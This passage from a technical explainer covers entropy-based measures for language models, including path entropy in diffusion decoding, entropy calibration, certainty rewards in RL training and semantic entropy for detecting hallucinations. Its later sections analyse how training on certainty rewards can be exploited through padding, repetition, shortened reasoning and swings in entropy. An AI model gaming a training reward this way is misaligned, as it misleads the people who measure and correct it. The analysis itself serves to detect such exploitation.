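where M is the set of masked positions and Hᵢ(x) is the token entropy at position i, given the tokens filled so far. Chen and colleagues define path entropy as the average state entropy over the N steps of a generation:

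path entropy = (1/N) Σ h(xₙ)

The two measures together are called denoising entropy. In a left-to-right model, path entropy counts each position once, when the model writes it. In a masked diffusion model, it counts each masked position at every step until the decoder fills it.

In the example with three blanks, the number has an entropy of log 4, or 1.39 nats, and each of the two words has an entropy of 0.69 nats. The blanks are filled one at a time, and the table compares filling the number first with filling it last.

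| State entropy (nats) | Number first | Number last |
|---|---|---|
| All three blanks masked | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| One blank filled | 0 | 0.69 |
| Two blanks filled | 0 | 0 |
| Path entropy | 0.31 | 0.54 |

Both orders give each of the four consistent texts a probability of ¼, and in both the entropies of the blanks when the decoder fills them add up to 1.39 nats. Path entropy is lower when the number comes first only because that order resolves the uncertainty sooner, so a low value doesn't by itself mean a better text. A decoder that always fills the position with the lowest entropy would start with one of the two words and follow the path with the higher path entropy.

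Answer length also affects path entropy. LLaDA writes into a fixed number of positions and fills the unused ones with padding, which is easy to predict once the answer has ended. Suppose the decoder fills 256 positions from left to right, and the state entropy is 0.5 nats until the answer ends and zero afterwards. A 64-token answer then has a path entropy of 0.125 nats and a 128-token answer has 0.25 nats, although the state entropy was the same while the model wrote each answer.

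### Selecting and steering paths

The simpler of the two algorithms is best-of-N selection with path entropy as the score. Every path gets the same amount of computation, even if it looks bad early on.

The other algorithm, entropy-guided sequential Monte Carlo, moves computation towards promising paths during the generation. It runs several partly filled texts, called particles, side by side. After a fixed number of steps, the software computes the state entropy h of each particle and gives it the weight

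w = exp(λ (1 − h / log V))

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. It then draws a new set of particles from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to these weights. A particle with low entropy may be copied several times, while one with high entropy may disappear. Copies of the same particle can diverge again because later steps involve random choices. At the end, the algorithm returns the particle with the lowest path entropy.

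The parameter λ controls how strongly the algorithm favours low entropy. Chen and colleagues set it to 5 for most LLaDA tests and to 10 for Countdown. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, log V is 17 bits, so at λ = 5 a particle with 1 bit less state entropy than another has 1.34 times its weight. The software applied this fairly gentle preference only three times per generation.

Both algorithms need paths that differ. In the LLaDA tests, the model always wrote the most probable token, so repeated runs would have been identical. Chen and colleagues therefore chose which position to fill at random from the decoder's two highest-ranked positions at each step, which made filling order the only source of variation between the candidates.

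### Correlation with perplexity

Chen and colleagues first tested path entropy on MDLM, a diffusion model with about 130 million parameters. MDLM generated texts of 1,024 tokens without a prompt, filling positions in random order. The researchers used a larger model, GPT-2 Large, to measure the perplexity of each text, which is e raised to the average surprisal per token. The correlation between path entropy and the logarithm of perplexity was between 0.85 and 0.89 for every number of steps they tried. Both measures fell when MDLM used more steps and so filled fewer positions at a time.

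This is weaker evidence of quality than it may appear, because perplexity itself measures predictability. The correlation shows that text that was predictable to the model generating it was also predictable to another model. Repetitive text would score well on both measures.

With four candidates and 256 steps, selection reduced perplexity from 68.5 to 52.3, and sequential Monte Carlo reduced it to 47.7. Diversity, measured as the entropy of the token frequencies within a text, barely changed (5.45 before, 5.39 and 5.40 after). The most aggressive version of a greedy search for low entropy reduced perplexity to 7.9, but diversity fell to 3.84. If the logarithms are natural, that fall is equivalent to going from about 230 equally frequent tokens to about 47.

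MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing, is a more independent check. Selection raised MDLM's score from 0.059 to 0.094, and sequential Monte Carlo raised it to 0.087. For ReMDM, a stronger sampler that can revise tokens it has already filled in, selection lowered the score from 0.427 to 0.412, while sequential Monte Carlo raised it to 0.456.

### Accuracy on LLaDA

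The tests with right and wrong answers are more informative. They cover GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA, 4×4 Sudoku and Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. All the methods used PC-Sampler, a decoder from *Empirical Analysis of Decoding Biases in Masked Diffusion Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). PC-Sampler ranks positions by the model's confidence but favours less common tokens and positions further to the left. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Every method except the single path used five paths.

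| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA | Countdown | Sudoku | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single path | 79.3 | 34.0 | 28.6 | 36.3 | 27.6 | 41.2 |
| Random choice | 79.3 | 33.9 | 28.5 | 36.4 | 27.5 | 41.1 |
| Majority voting | 79.0 | 33.7 | 28.3 | 36.9 | 27.0 | 41.0 |
| Highest likelihood | 79.5 | 34.2 | 28.4 | 37.3 | 27.8 | 41.4 |
| Lowest path entropy | 79.9 | 35.1 | 28.8 | 42.3 | 28.3 | 42.9 |
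| Entropy-guided sequential Monte Carlo | 81.4 | 35.8 | 29.0 | 40.5 | 29.4 | 43.2 |

Selecting by path entropy gained 1.7 points over a single path, while selecting by likelihood, the sum of the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens, gained 0.3. But about 70% of the gain from path entropy came from Countdown, and the average gain on the other four tests was 0.7 points. The gain from sequential Monte Carlo was more evenly spread, at 4.2 points on Countdown and an average of 1.5 on the other four.

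Selection by path entropy raised accuracy on GPQA by only 0.27 points, or about one question out of 448. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%. LLaDA's 28.6% suggests that it lacks the knowledge to answer most of them, and a different filling order can't do much about that.

It is less clear why Countdown benefits so much. The model may be more certain about the remaining steps when its calculation is on course for the target than when it has gone wrong. On LLaDA-1.5, a version of the model with further training, selection raised the average from 43.4% to 44.8%, and about 70% of the gain again came from Countdown. Sequential Monte Carlo did no better than selection on this model.

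Majority voting, which was hard to beat in left-to-right models, brought no improvement here. The five paths are probably too similar for voting to help, since they differ only in filling order. On Countdown, correct calculations can also take different forms, which splits the vote. These results therefore don't show that path entropy would beat voting among more varied candidates.

Chen and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 1.61 to 1.85 points for the average gain from selection. They calculated it from five repeated runs on the same questions, so it reflects randomness in the search but not in the choice of questions. The wider system isn't entirely label-free. PC-Sampler's preference for positions on the left was set to one strength for Sudoku, another for Countdown and a third for the other three tests. Huang and colleagues say that searching for the best strength requires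 correct answers, though they also offer an automatic alternative.

The gains are smaller when the decoder is already good. On programming tasks with a model of 0.5 billion parameters, the two algorithms added between 1.5 and 3.4 points on average to four weak decoders, but only about half a point to P2, the best of the five, which goes back and replaces its least confident tokens.

A GSM8K-length answer took 10.6 seconds with a single PC-Sampler path and 52.8 seconds with sequential Monte Carlo over five paths, or particles. Running the particles in parallel reduced the time to 31.2 seconds but nearly tripled peak memory. The method may be more useful when combined with a fast decoder. Fast-dLLM, which fills every sufficiently confident position in a block at once, scored 78.2% on GSM8K in 1.8 seconds per answer. With five parallel particles, it scored 79.6% in 5.3 seconds, which was faster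 and slightly more accurate than a single PC-Sampler path.

### Why filling the lowest-entropy position first can fail

Always filling the position with the lowest entropy can greatly reduce accuracy, though it might seem like an easy way to get a low path entropy. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, LLaDA solved only 2.2% of GSM8K problems with this rule, against 48.8% with a random order. It solved 77.9% when it worked through eight blocks from left to right and first filled the positions where it was most confident within each block.

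Most of the damage seems to come from the token that marks the end of a text. LLaDA's training also used this token as padding, as *Taming Masked Diffusion Language Models via Consistency Trajectory Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, so the model learned to predict long runs of it. When every position is still masked, the model predicts the words of the answer with low confidence but predicts padding in the last positions with fairly high confidence. The decoder therefore fills those positions first. In an example that *VoidPadding* (2026) analyses, the end tokens then spread leftwards, because each one made another end token more likely just before it, and they took up space needed for the answer. When the model could no longer attend to the end tokens already placed, it answered correctly.

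*Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback* (Makarov, Xu and Kang, 2026) measured the resulting loss of accuracy. LLaDA solved 13.2% of 440 GSM8K problems when the decoder, at each step, filled whichever of 256 positions the model was most confident about. Allowing the end token only at the leftmost masked position raised this to 64.5%, and filling strictly from left to right raised it to 79.3%. Premature endings therefore account for about 51 points of the loss and the order of the other tokens for about 15. *Pitfalls of Dependency-Ready Decoding for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also reports that a simple fix for the end token produces double-digit gains for some confidence-based orders.

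The remaining loss is related to which tokens are easy to predict. Huang and colleagues found that confidence-based decoding works inwards from both ends of the text and favours punctuation, line breaks and common words. These tokens made up 41.7% of its output, compared with 20.9% for a left-to-right model. The decoder also tended to fill in the final answer before the reasoning that should lead to it, while the answer's entropy was still high. Accuracy rose when they made the decoder skip some of the trivial tokens.

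The 2.2% figure may be unusually low. Huang and colleagues report 60.9% for the same rule with the same model, answer length and number of worked examples in the prompt. Both papers report 48.8% for random order. Their results for the rule match on GPQA, Countdown and Sudoku and differ only on the two mathematics tests. Neither paper explains the difference. A third paper, *TABES* (Saini, Saha and colleagues, 2026), reports 66.7% and 75.4% for the base version of LLaDA, depending on the length allowed.

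Differences in the prompt or in the handling of the end token could explain the gap. Makarov and colleagues raised accuracy from 13.2% to 27.5% by changing only the template that formats the prompt. The lowest-entropy rule is fragile, and it also did much worse than left-to-right blocks in the results of Huang and colleagues. But it isn't always worse than a random order on GSM8K.

Left-to-right order isn't always best. On Sudoku, filling the most confident position first solved 23.8% of puzzles, while the lowest-entropy rule solved 1.6% and left-to-right blocks solved none.

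Selection by path entropy avoids the worst of these problems because PC-Sampler has already steered the candidates away from premature endings. Path entropy alone might miss them, because an answer that stops too early leaves many easy positions to fill. It therefore makes sense to improve the decoding order first. On GSM8K, doing so can raise accuracy by tens of points, while choosing among five paths from a good decoder added less than one.

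### What the theory supports

Chen and colleagues justify their method with three propositions. In one, they prove that the joint entropy of all the masked tokens is at most the sum of their separate entropies, which equals the state entropy times the number of masked positions. In the example with three blanks, the joint entropy is 1.39 nats and the sum is 2.77. A low state entropy therefore guarantees that the model has little uncertainty about the rest of the text, given what it has already written.

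Another proposition links state entropy to the training loss, which is the average surprisal of the true tokens at the masked positions. If ε is the model's prediction error, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the claim is

average loss − h ≤ ε + √(ε/2) log V

The proof shows this for the expected loss, not for each text. The bound is also loose. With ε = 0.01 nats and a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the right-hand side is 0.84 nats, almost as much as the entropy of the whole Bank of Canada distribution. The paper drops a term because it vanishes as ε approaches zero, but at ε = 0.01 that term can add as much as another 0.26 nats.

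A bigger problem is that the loss is measured on real texts with some tokens masked, whereas during generation the filled tokens are the model's own predictions. If one of them is wrong, the model may predict the rest with great confidence based on that error, and low state entropy no longer shows that its predictions are accurate.

The remaining proposition compares generated paths with reference paths, which come from masking real texts step by step and reading the steps in reverse. If μ is the mean path entropy of the generated paths, μ₀ that of the reference paths, and B the highest possible path entropy, then

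divergence ≥ (μ − μ₀)² / (2B²)

The divergence on the left measures how far the generated paths as a whole are from the reference paths. Because the difference is squared, a mean below μ₀ gives the same lower bound as one equally far above it. With B = 10 and μ₀ = 5, the bound is 0.02 for a mean of either 3 or 7, and it rises to 0.125 for a mean of zero. A model that only repeated one word would have a path entropy close to zero, so it would provably be far from real text.

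This result supports matching the reference entropy rather than minimising entropy. Lowering path entropy helps close the gap only while generated paths have higher entropy than the reference. Even an exact match wouldn't guarantee good text, because two very different sets of paths can have the same mean entropy. The proposition also concerns averages over whole distributions, so it doesn't directly justify preferring one of five answers to the same question.

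Chen and colleagues recognise the danger of going too low. Assuming that path entropies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, they calculate that selection stays above the reference as long as

N ≤ exp(½ ((μ − μ₀) / σ)²)

This allows seven candidates if the gap is two standard deviations. If the gap is one standard deviation, it allows only one, so there should be no selection. The formula is conservative for small N because it overestimates how far the lowest value falls below the mean. For five values, it gives an average distance of 1.79 standard deviations, but the exact figure is 1.16.

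For sequential Monte Carlo, they argue that some value of λ makes the mean path entropy equal the reference. Finding it would require measuring path entropy on real texts of the same kind. In practice, both algorithms simply return the lowest path entropy they find, and the small number of paths is what keeps them from overshooting. (The next section takes up the general case against minimising entropy.)

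### Looking ahead before filling a position

Path selection compares complete or partly filled texts. Saini and colleagues instead use entropy to choose which position to fill next. Their lookahead method picks the position expected to most reduce the total entropy of the remaining masks. In the example with three blanks, filling the number reduces that total to zero, while filling *odd* or *even* leaves 1.39 nats. The method therefore picks the number, although it has the highest entropy of the three.

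Trying every position would be slow, so the method estimates all the effects from one gradient computation. It measures how the entropy elsewhere would change if the mask at a position shifted slightly toward a blend of the tokens predicted there, weighted by their probabilities. A theorem bounds the estimate's error, but only relative to the effect of inserting the full blend, whereas a real decoder inserts a single token. Because a blend of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is neither odd nor even, the estimate could miss the information that makes the number worth filling first.

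The score also penalizes filling very low-entropy positions early. Without this penalty, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 73.9% to 72.4%, which fits the finding that a decoder can fill easy positions too soon. The size of the penalty depends on a setting that Saini and colleagues tuned on a small validation set.

On the base version of LLaDA, lookahead beat the lowest-entropy rule in all 12 combinations of six tests and two answer lengths, by 1.1 to 25.7 points, with the largest gain on Sudoku. Lookahead was only about 0.1 points better on average than LookUM, an earlier method that simulates several continuations. Its main advantage over LookUM is speed. A GSM8K run took 1.94 hours with lookahead and 1.76 hours with plain confidence-based decoding.

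### Filling positions up to an entropy budget

Entropy can also determine how many positions to fill at once. *Confidence-Based Decoding is Provably Efficient for Diffusion Language Models under Random Ordering* (Cai and Li, 2026) analyses a decoder that goes through the masked positions in random order, filling them until their total entropy exceeds a threshold. It then recomputes the predictions and starts again. The rule works because the error from filling positions together can't exceed the sum of their entropies. When many positions have very low entropy, the decoder can fill them all in one step with little error.

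They prove that this decoder can get within a divergence ε of the distribution of real texts in an expected number of steps proportional to H/ε, up to a logarithmic factor, where H is the entropy of that distribution. If H is small compared with the length of the text, the decoder takes far fewer steps than there are tokens. It doesn't need to know H in advance.

The theorem is about reproducing a distribution quickly, so it doesn't show that low-entropy answers are more likely to be right. Because it also assumes that positions are filled in a random order, it doesn't support filling the lowest-entropy position first.

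Makarov and colleagues tested a practical rule that applies the budget to the positions the decoder skips. The decoder fills a confident position only if the masked positions to its left have a total entropy of at most 4 nats. With a single block of 256 positions, this rule raised LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K from 50.6% to 73.2% with one prompt and from 35.5% to 80.8% with another. It raised the accuracy of another model, Fast-dLLM v2, by only about one percentage point, while filling confident positions strictly from left to right raised it by six.

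### Detecting hallucinations from the denoising trace

Dilution affects denoising traces too. In *DynHD*, Qian, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that the average entropy curves of right and wrong answers were almost indistinguishable when they included every position, because padding dominated the average. When they looked only at the positions with the highest entropy, it fell steadily for right answers but tended to level off or rise again late in denoising for wrong ones.

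The DynHD detector ignores padding and records the mean entropy, the highest entropy and the average of the few highest entropies at each step. One network, trained only on questions the model answered correctly, predicts how these values should develop for a given question. A second network compares the prediction with the recorded values and estimates whether the answer is a hallucination.

Qian and colleagues tested it on three sets of factual and common-sense questions. On LLaDA, its average AUROC was 0.842, compared with 0.720 for TraceDet, an earlier detector that also uses the denoising trace, and 0.559 for semantic entropy. On Dream, another diffusion model, its lead over TraceDet was much smaller (0.843 to 0.808), and TraceDet did better in two of the six settings.

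DynHD is trained on labelled answers, so its lead over semantic entropy doesn't show that denoising traces are a better label-free signal. Average token entropy, which needs no labels, had an AUROC of only 0.578 on LLaDA. DynHD also takes the question as input, so it may partly learn which kinds of question the model gets wrong. Comparing it with a detector trained on the question alone would show how much the entropy trace adds.

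## What happens when low entropy becomes the target

Choosing the lowest-entropy answer from five candidates optimizes only weakly for low entropy, because all five are ordinary outputs of the model. Searching for low entropy at every decoding step, or rewarding it in training, optimizes for it much more strongly. Both can produce low-quality text that scores well. For example, a greedy entropy search made a diffusion model's text more predictable but much less diverse.

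### Why the most probable text is often dull

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and someone flips it 20 times. The most probable sequence is 20 heads, as Ahmed and Singh point out, but its probability is just 0.08%. Each sequence with 13, 14 or 15 heads is less probable, but there are so many that together they have a 53% chance of occurring. The entropy of the 20 flips is 12.2 nats. Any sequence with 14 heads has exactly that surprisal, while 20 heads has a surprisal of 7.1 nats.

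Human writing is more like a model's typical sequences than its most probable one. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, propose that text seems natural when its sequence surprisal is close to the model's sequence entropy. Text with much less surprisal tends to be dull, and text with much more is hard to follow. The paradox is that quality rises with probability up to a point and then falls. In machine translation, the most probable output is often an empty string, probably because the model divides its probability among many wordings of a translation, whereas the empty string has only one form.

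To test the idea, Meister and colleagues asked people to rate stories and news summaries that two models had written with several decoding methods. They estimated the entropy for each prompt from 100 samples. For stories, the surprisal of the human-written and top-rated texts clustered around the entropy, while the worst-rated texts mostly had much lower surprisal. Dividing by length gave the same pattern.

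Several of the decoding methods, such as greedy and beam search, favor probable text, so the test is better evidence about dull text than about incoherent text. The story ratings also measured fluency and naturalness, not correctness. For a short factual question, the most probable answer may well be the best one.

### The stable entropy zone

Arora, O'Donnell and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Entropy Hypothesis and Entropy-Aware Decoding*, measured entropy at individual steps instead of over whole texts. They ran a model on real text, smoothed its token entropy by averaging over a few recent steps, and took the mean across many texts. For GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia, this mean stayed close to 2.9 nats over 128 tokens. The stable entropy zone is the range within 1.5 standard deviations of the mean, and it contains about 87% of the smoothed values. The mean was between 2.6 and 3.9 nats for other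 models and kinds of text, so each combination of model and text type needs its own zone.

When GPT-2 XL continued Wikipedia passages with greedy or beam search, its entropy fell far below the zone and the text became repetitive. Across decoding settings, time spent below the zone correlated with repetition (0.96). Time spent above it correlated negatively with word overlap between the output and the real continuation (−0.93). Beam search caused far fewer problems in translation and summarisation, where the source text limits what the model can sensibly write and entropy mostly stayed inside the zone.

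These correlations come from comparing decoding settings, some of them extreme, so they don't show that the zone can identify the better of two similar texts. Repetition may cause low entropy rather than result from it, but leaving the zone is a useful warning either way.

### Entropy calibration

A model is entropy-calibrated if the average surprisal of its own outputs equals the average surprisal it gives to real text:

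H(own outputs) = L(real text)

The left side is the sequence entropy, averaged over prompts, and the right side is the log loss. The model's text is too random if the entropy is higher than the log loss and too predictable if it is lower.

Suppose the Bank of Canada raises, cuts and holds rates with frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, as the model predicts. Entropy and log loss are then both 0.90 nats. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces entropy to 0.59 but raises log loss to 1.02, because the model now gives *hold* a probability of only 0.02 although the bank still holds rates 10% of the time. Log loss therefore also measures diversity, since a model can keep it low only by giving some probability to everything that real text contains.

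Models tend to lose calibration as they write. During training they read real text, but during generation they read their own, including any mistakes. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, study a simplified model that goes off course whenever it generates a token it saw only once in training. If token frequencies follow a power law with exponent α, the chance of this at each step is proportional to

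m^(1/α − 1)

where m is the number of training tokens. With α = 1.5, a thousand times more data makes the chance ten times smaller. With α = 1.1 it only about halves, because more data keeps bringing in new rare tokens.

Cao and colleagues measured an α of about 1 for encyclopedia articles and stories, and 1.5 for code. They then tested 19 base models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters on generations of up to 1,024 tokens. Log loss on real text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy of generated text rose. In the newer model families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, a model ten times larger had a calibration gap about 26% smaller on ordinary text and 55% smaller on code. In the older families, size made almost no difference on ordinary text.

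This seems to conflict with Asvin G. and Lindsey's finding that the entropy of a base Llama-3.1-70B stayed roughly flat at a temperature of 1. Different texts and lengths may explain the discrepancy, so the drift is worth measuring for the model and task in question.

Lowering the temperature removes the excess entropy but raises the log loss, as in the Bank of Canada example. The temperature needed to remove the excess was similar for small and large models. Instruction tuning had the same two effects, and it left the largest models with too little entropy. Reducing entropy may therefore improve text from a base model but worsen text from a chat model.

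Cao and colleagues prove that it is possible in principle to calibrate a model without raising its log loss, by adjusting each token's probability according to how much entropy would follow it. Their procedure needs a separate predictor for every step and every token in the vocabulary, so nobody could run it in practice.

### Entropy-aligned decoding

The decoding method of Ahmed and Singh, called EPIC, is a practical version of this idea. For each possible next token, it estimates F, the total entropy of the next few tokens if the decoder picks that one, and changes the token's probability p to

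p′ ∝ p × exp(−αF)

They looked four tokens ahead. The largest α they needed was 0.2. At that value, if one token is followed by 5 nats more entropy than another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by 0.37. A negative α favours tokens that lead to more varied text. To save time, the software skips tokens that could not be chosen even with the most favourable F. They estimate that this leaves about four tokens to examine at each step.

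The method chooses the α that gives the lowest log loss on held-out text or on a larger model's outputs. This α provably also makes the average F match. The method therefore needs reference text but no correct answers.

Ahmed and Singh describe the method as suppressing both repetition and gibberish, but for any given α the formula pushes entropy in only one direction. It corrects the average entropy but doesn't keep each text's entropy within a range. The proof also assumes that the preceding text is real, whereas drift arises when a model continues its own output. In their experiments, however, the entropy of the generated text followed the target closely.

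In the writing tests, a language model compared EPIC's outputs with those of min-p, a sampling rule that excludes improbable tokens. EPIC won 58% of the comparisons on stories and 56% on news summaries, while the best other methods won 54% and 52%. EPIC's stories were also less similar to one another than those of every other method except sampling at a temperature of 1.5, which produced gibberish.

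On a random subset of GSM8K, EPIC solved 85.4% of the problems and greedy decoding solved 79.3%. All the accuracies in this comparison are multiples of 1/82, which suggests that the subset had only 82 problems and that EPIC solved five more than greedy decoding. A difference of five problems out of 82 is too small to show that matching entropy improves reasoning.

### Entropy as a training reward

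Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several responses to a prompt, each response receives a reward, and training makes those with above-average rewards more probable. The reward usually depends on whether the answer is right. Some researchers have instead used a measure of the model's certainty as the reward, which can be computed without labeled answers.

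| Reward | Value for a response of T tokens |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ self-certaintyₜ |
| Token entropy | −(1/T) Σ Hₜ |
| Log-probability | (1/T) Σ log pₜ(chosen token) |
| Probability gap | (1/T) Σ (highest pₜ − second-highest pₜ) |

The third reward often goes by the name of trajectory entropy, but it is surprisal per token with the sign reversed.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems with each of these rewards and, for comparison, with a reward for passing test cases. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the model trained with the token-entropy reward reached 16.6% accuracy after 30 steps, compared with 15.4% after 100 steps for the test-case reward. But accuracy then fell with all four certainty rewards. Self-certainty did worst, dropping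 from a peak of 15.2% to 9.3% by step 200.

Even the early gains may have little to do with certainty. When Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a longer response limit, random rewards gave 15.2%, compared with 14.5% for the best certainty reward and 18.5% for test cases. Random rewards also did about as well as certainty rewards on a 7-billion-parameter coding model.

Qwen3-4B was the exception. Training it on self-certainty gave 41.5% on one version of LiveCodeBench, compared with 34.6% for training on test cases, and the lead lasted until training ended at step 105. The two were level on a later version of the benchmark. Jin and colleagues attribute the result to the model's greater capacity, but the 7-billion-parameter model showed no such benefit. They didn't try random rewards on Qwen3-4B, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from self-certainty.

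Certainty rewards may still be useful for a short warm-up. After 50 steps of self-certainty training, 40 steps with test cases brought the model to 15.1%, about the same as training with test cases throughout. Switching to test cases at step 105 instead gave 12.0%.

### Rewarding a fall in entropy

Two methods from 2026 reward the model for becoming more certain as it reasons, rather than for being certain throughout. Both give this entropy-based bonus only when the final answer is correct, so both need labels.

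Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ETR*, divide a response into steps at blank lines and measure the next-token entropy Hₜ after each step. Adding up all the drops would give only the first entropy minus the last. Their reward instead uses a running trend:

Sₜ = 0.9 Sₜ₋₁ + (Hₜ₋₁ − Hₜ)

with S₁ = 0. The entropy reward is the sum of all the Sₜ, so early drops count more than late ones. A wrong answer gets −1, and a right answer gets 1 plus a multiple of the entropy reward.

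| Entropy after each step (nats) | First minus last | Entropy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.17 |
| 1.0, 0.2, 1.0, 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.45 |
| 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 1.0, then 0.2 nine times | 0.8 | 4.90 |

In the last row, six extra steps with no change in entropy more than double the reward, so the formula can reward padding. In practice, responses became shorter. For a distilled model with 7 billion parameters, average length over four tests fell from 8,500 to 2,800 tokens and accuracy rose from 58.1% to 68.0%. Some of the accuracy gain probably came from more responses finishing within the 16,384-token limit. About half of the gain also appeared when Xiong and colleagues rewarded only the difference between the first and last entropy.

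Without the reward for correct answers, accuracy fell below the untrained model's on all three mathematics tests. On AMC 2023, a school competition, it fell from 80.0% to 65.0%.

The method in *ERR+* counts drops between consecutive tokens and ignores rises. For each reasoning token, it computes

rₜ = max(Hₜ₋₁ − Hₜ − 0.01, 0)

and divides the sum of these values by log(T + 1), where T is the number of reasoning tokens. A right answer earns 1 plus 0.3 times the result, up to a maximum of 1.5. A second phase of training rewards responses that are shorter than others for the same prompt. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the best of four runs averaged 68.4% over five tests, compared with 64.2% for training on correctness alone. The mean of the four runs was 66.1%.

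Because the reward doesn't penalize rises, a response whose entropy swings up and down gets a higher reward than one whose entropy falls once. *ERR+* includes two checks for this kind of exploitation, but neither is convincing. The first found that total rises and total drops stayed about equal, which is true of almost any long trace because the two totals differ only by the gap between the first and last entropy. The second found that the number of changes of direction fell from 1,013 to 610 per response, but responses also got shorter, and the rate per token hardly changed (0.44 and 0.46).

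The published figures also raise doubts about whether the bonus had much effect. After the first phase, a typical response to a GSM8K problem had about 1,600 tokens and 281 nats of rewarded drops. The formula gives a bonus of about 11 for this, but the bonus is capped at 0.5, so nearly every correct answer would receive the same reward. Either the software scales the bonus differently or the improvement has another cause.

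Both papers argue that rewarding a fall in entropy works better than penalising entropy throughout, but their evidence conflicts. Both report tests of PEAR, an earlier method that penalises entropy during reasoning, on Qwen3-4B. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, PEAR raised average accuracy from 69.5% to 77.2%, level with their own method. In *ERR+*, it lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 78.2%. The training problems and tests differed, so the effect of an entropy penalty seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

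### Signs that training is exploiting the score

A sudden change in response length is one of the easiest signs to monitor. Jin and colleagues found that average length fell from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by step 100 with the certainty rewards, but stayed near 5,300 when they trained on test cases. With the certainty rewards, words associated with reasoning also became much rarer. Later in training, three of the four rewards led to responses of about 8,000 tokens, close to the limit.

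Average token entropy can fall when a response is shortened to leave out uncertain reasoning or lengthened with repetition that dilutes it. For example, if a response has 1,000 tokens with an average entropy of 0.3 nats, adding 7,000 repeated tokens at 0.01 nats each lowers the average to about 0.05. Summed path entropy would not reward this padding, but it would reward short answers even more strongly.

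Repetition is therefore worth measuring separately, for instance as the share of short phrases that occur more than once. Jin and colleagues' repetition measure rose from 0.001 to between 0.017 and 0.030 with certainty rewards, but only to 0.002 with test cases.

Sampling many answers to the same prompt reveals a loss of variety. With the probability-gap reward, the share of AIME 2024 problems with at least one right answer among 32 samples fell from 76.7% to 60.0% between training steps 80 and 105. This drop limits how well any method of choosing among the samples can do, and the loss of variety makes agreement between them less informative.

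Rising confidence without rising accuracy is the clearest sign, but checking for it requires some labelled problems. In the same experiments, surprisal per token fell from 1.05 to between 0.10 and 0.21 while accuracy stagnated or fell. Certainty rose for both correct and incorrect programs, so it distinguished them less well than in the model trained on test cases. An entropy threshold chosen before such training is unlikely to work afterwards, and anyone still using entropy to detect errors would need to test it again on the trained model.

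## Measuring disagreement in meaning across several answers

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning, regardless of wording. It usually detects wrong answers better than measures based on the exact wording of the same answers. But it requires several answers to every question, and it can't detect an error that the model repeats in all of them.

### Separating meaning from wording

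Suppose a model puts nearly all its probability on answers that name Paris as the capital of France, but splits it evenly between "Paris is France's capital" and "France's capital is Paris". The first token then has high entropy, even though both answers mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed semantic entropy to leave out this uncertainty about wording.

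A text determines its own meaning, so the chain rule splits the uncertainty about the whole text in two:

sequence entropy = semantic entropy + average entropy of the wording, given the meaning

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three texts is 0.94 nats. Merging the first two, which mean the same thing, gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a semantic entropy of 0.33 nats, so the other 0.62 nats come only from differences in wording. Summed path entropy, averaged over samples, estimates the entropy over texts, so it always includes the part due to wording.

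### The algorithm

Computing semantic entropy takes four steps.

1. The model generates several answers to the same question, at a temperature above zero so that they can differ.
2. Software groups the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that neither could be true while the other was false.
3. The software adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
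4. It computes the entropy of the group probabilities.

For the second step, Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. They put the question in front of each answer, because "Paris" on its own isn't a claim. When they labelled 300 answers by hand, the grouping was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages.

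The third step is difficult because the sampled answers are only a few of the texts the model could write, and their probabilities don't add up to one. The 2023 paper averages −log p over the groups, counting each group once, and describes the result as an unbiased estimate, which can't be right in general. With the exact probabilities for Paris and London, the formula gives 1.20 nats instead of 0.33, because it gives the improbable answer the same weight as the probable one.

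A later version by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, avoids this problem by dividing the group probabilities by their total before applying the usual entropy formula. It also replaces each answer's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that long answers don't count for less just because they have more tokens.

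Farquhar and colleagues also introduced discrete semantic entropy, which estimates each group's probability as its share of the sampled answers. This version works with services that return only text, and it performed about as well as the one that uses token probabilities.

### Ten answers about a capital

Suppose a model gives ten answers to the question about France, all worded differently. Six mean Paris, three mean Lyon and one means Marseille.

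| Meaning | Answers | Share | Share × surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Lyon | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Marseille | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Semantic entropy | | | 0.90 |

The result matches the entropy of the Bank of Canada sentence because the proportions are the same. Counting exact texts gives log 10, or 2.30 nats, because no two answers are identical. It would give the same value if all ten differently worded answers meant Paris, or if each named a different city. Semantic entropy would be zero in the first case and 2.30 nats in the second.

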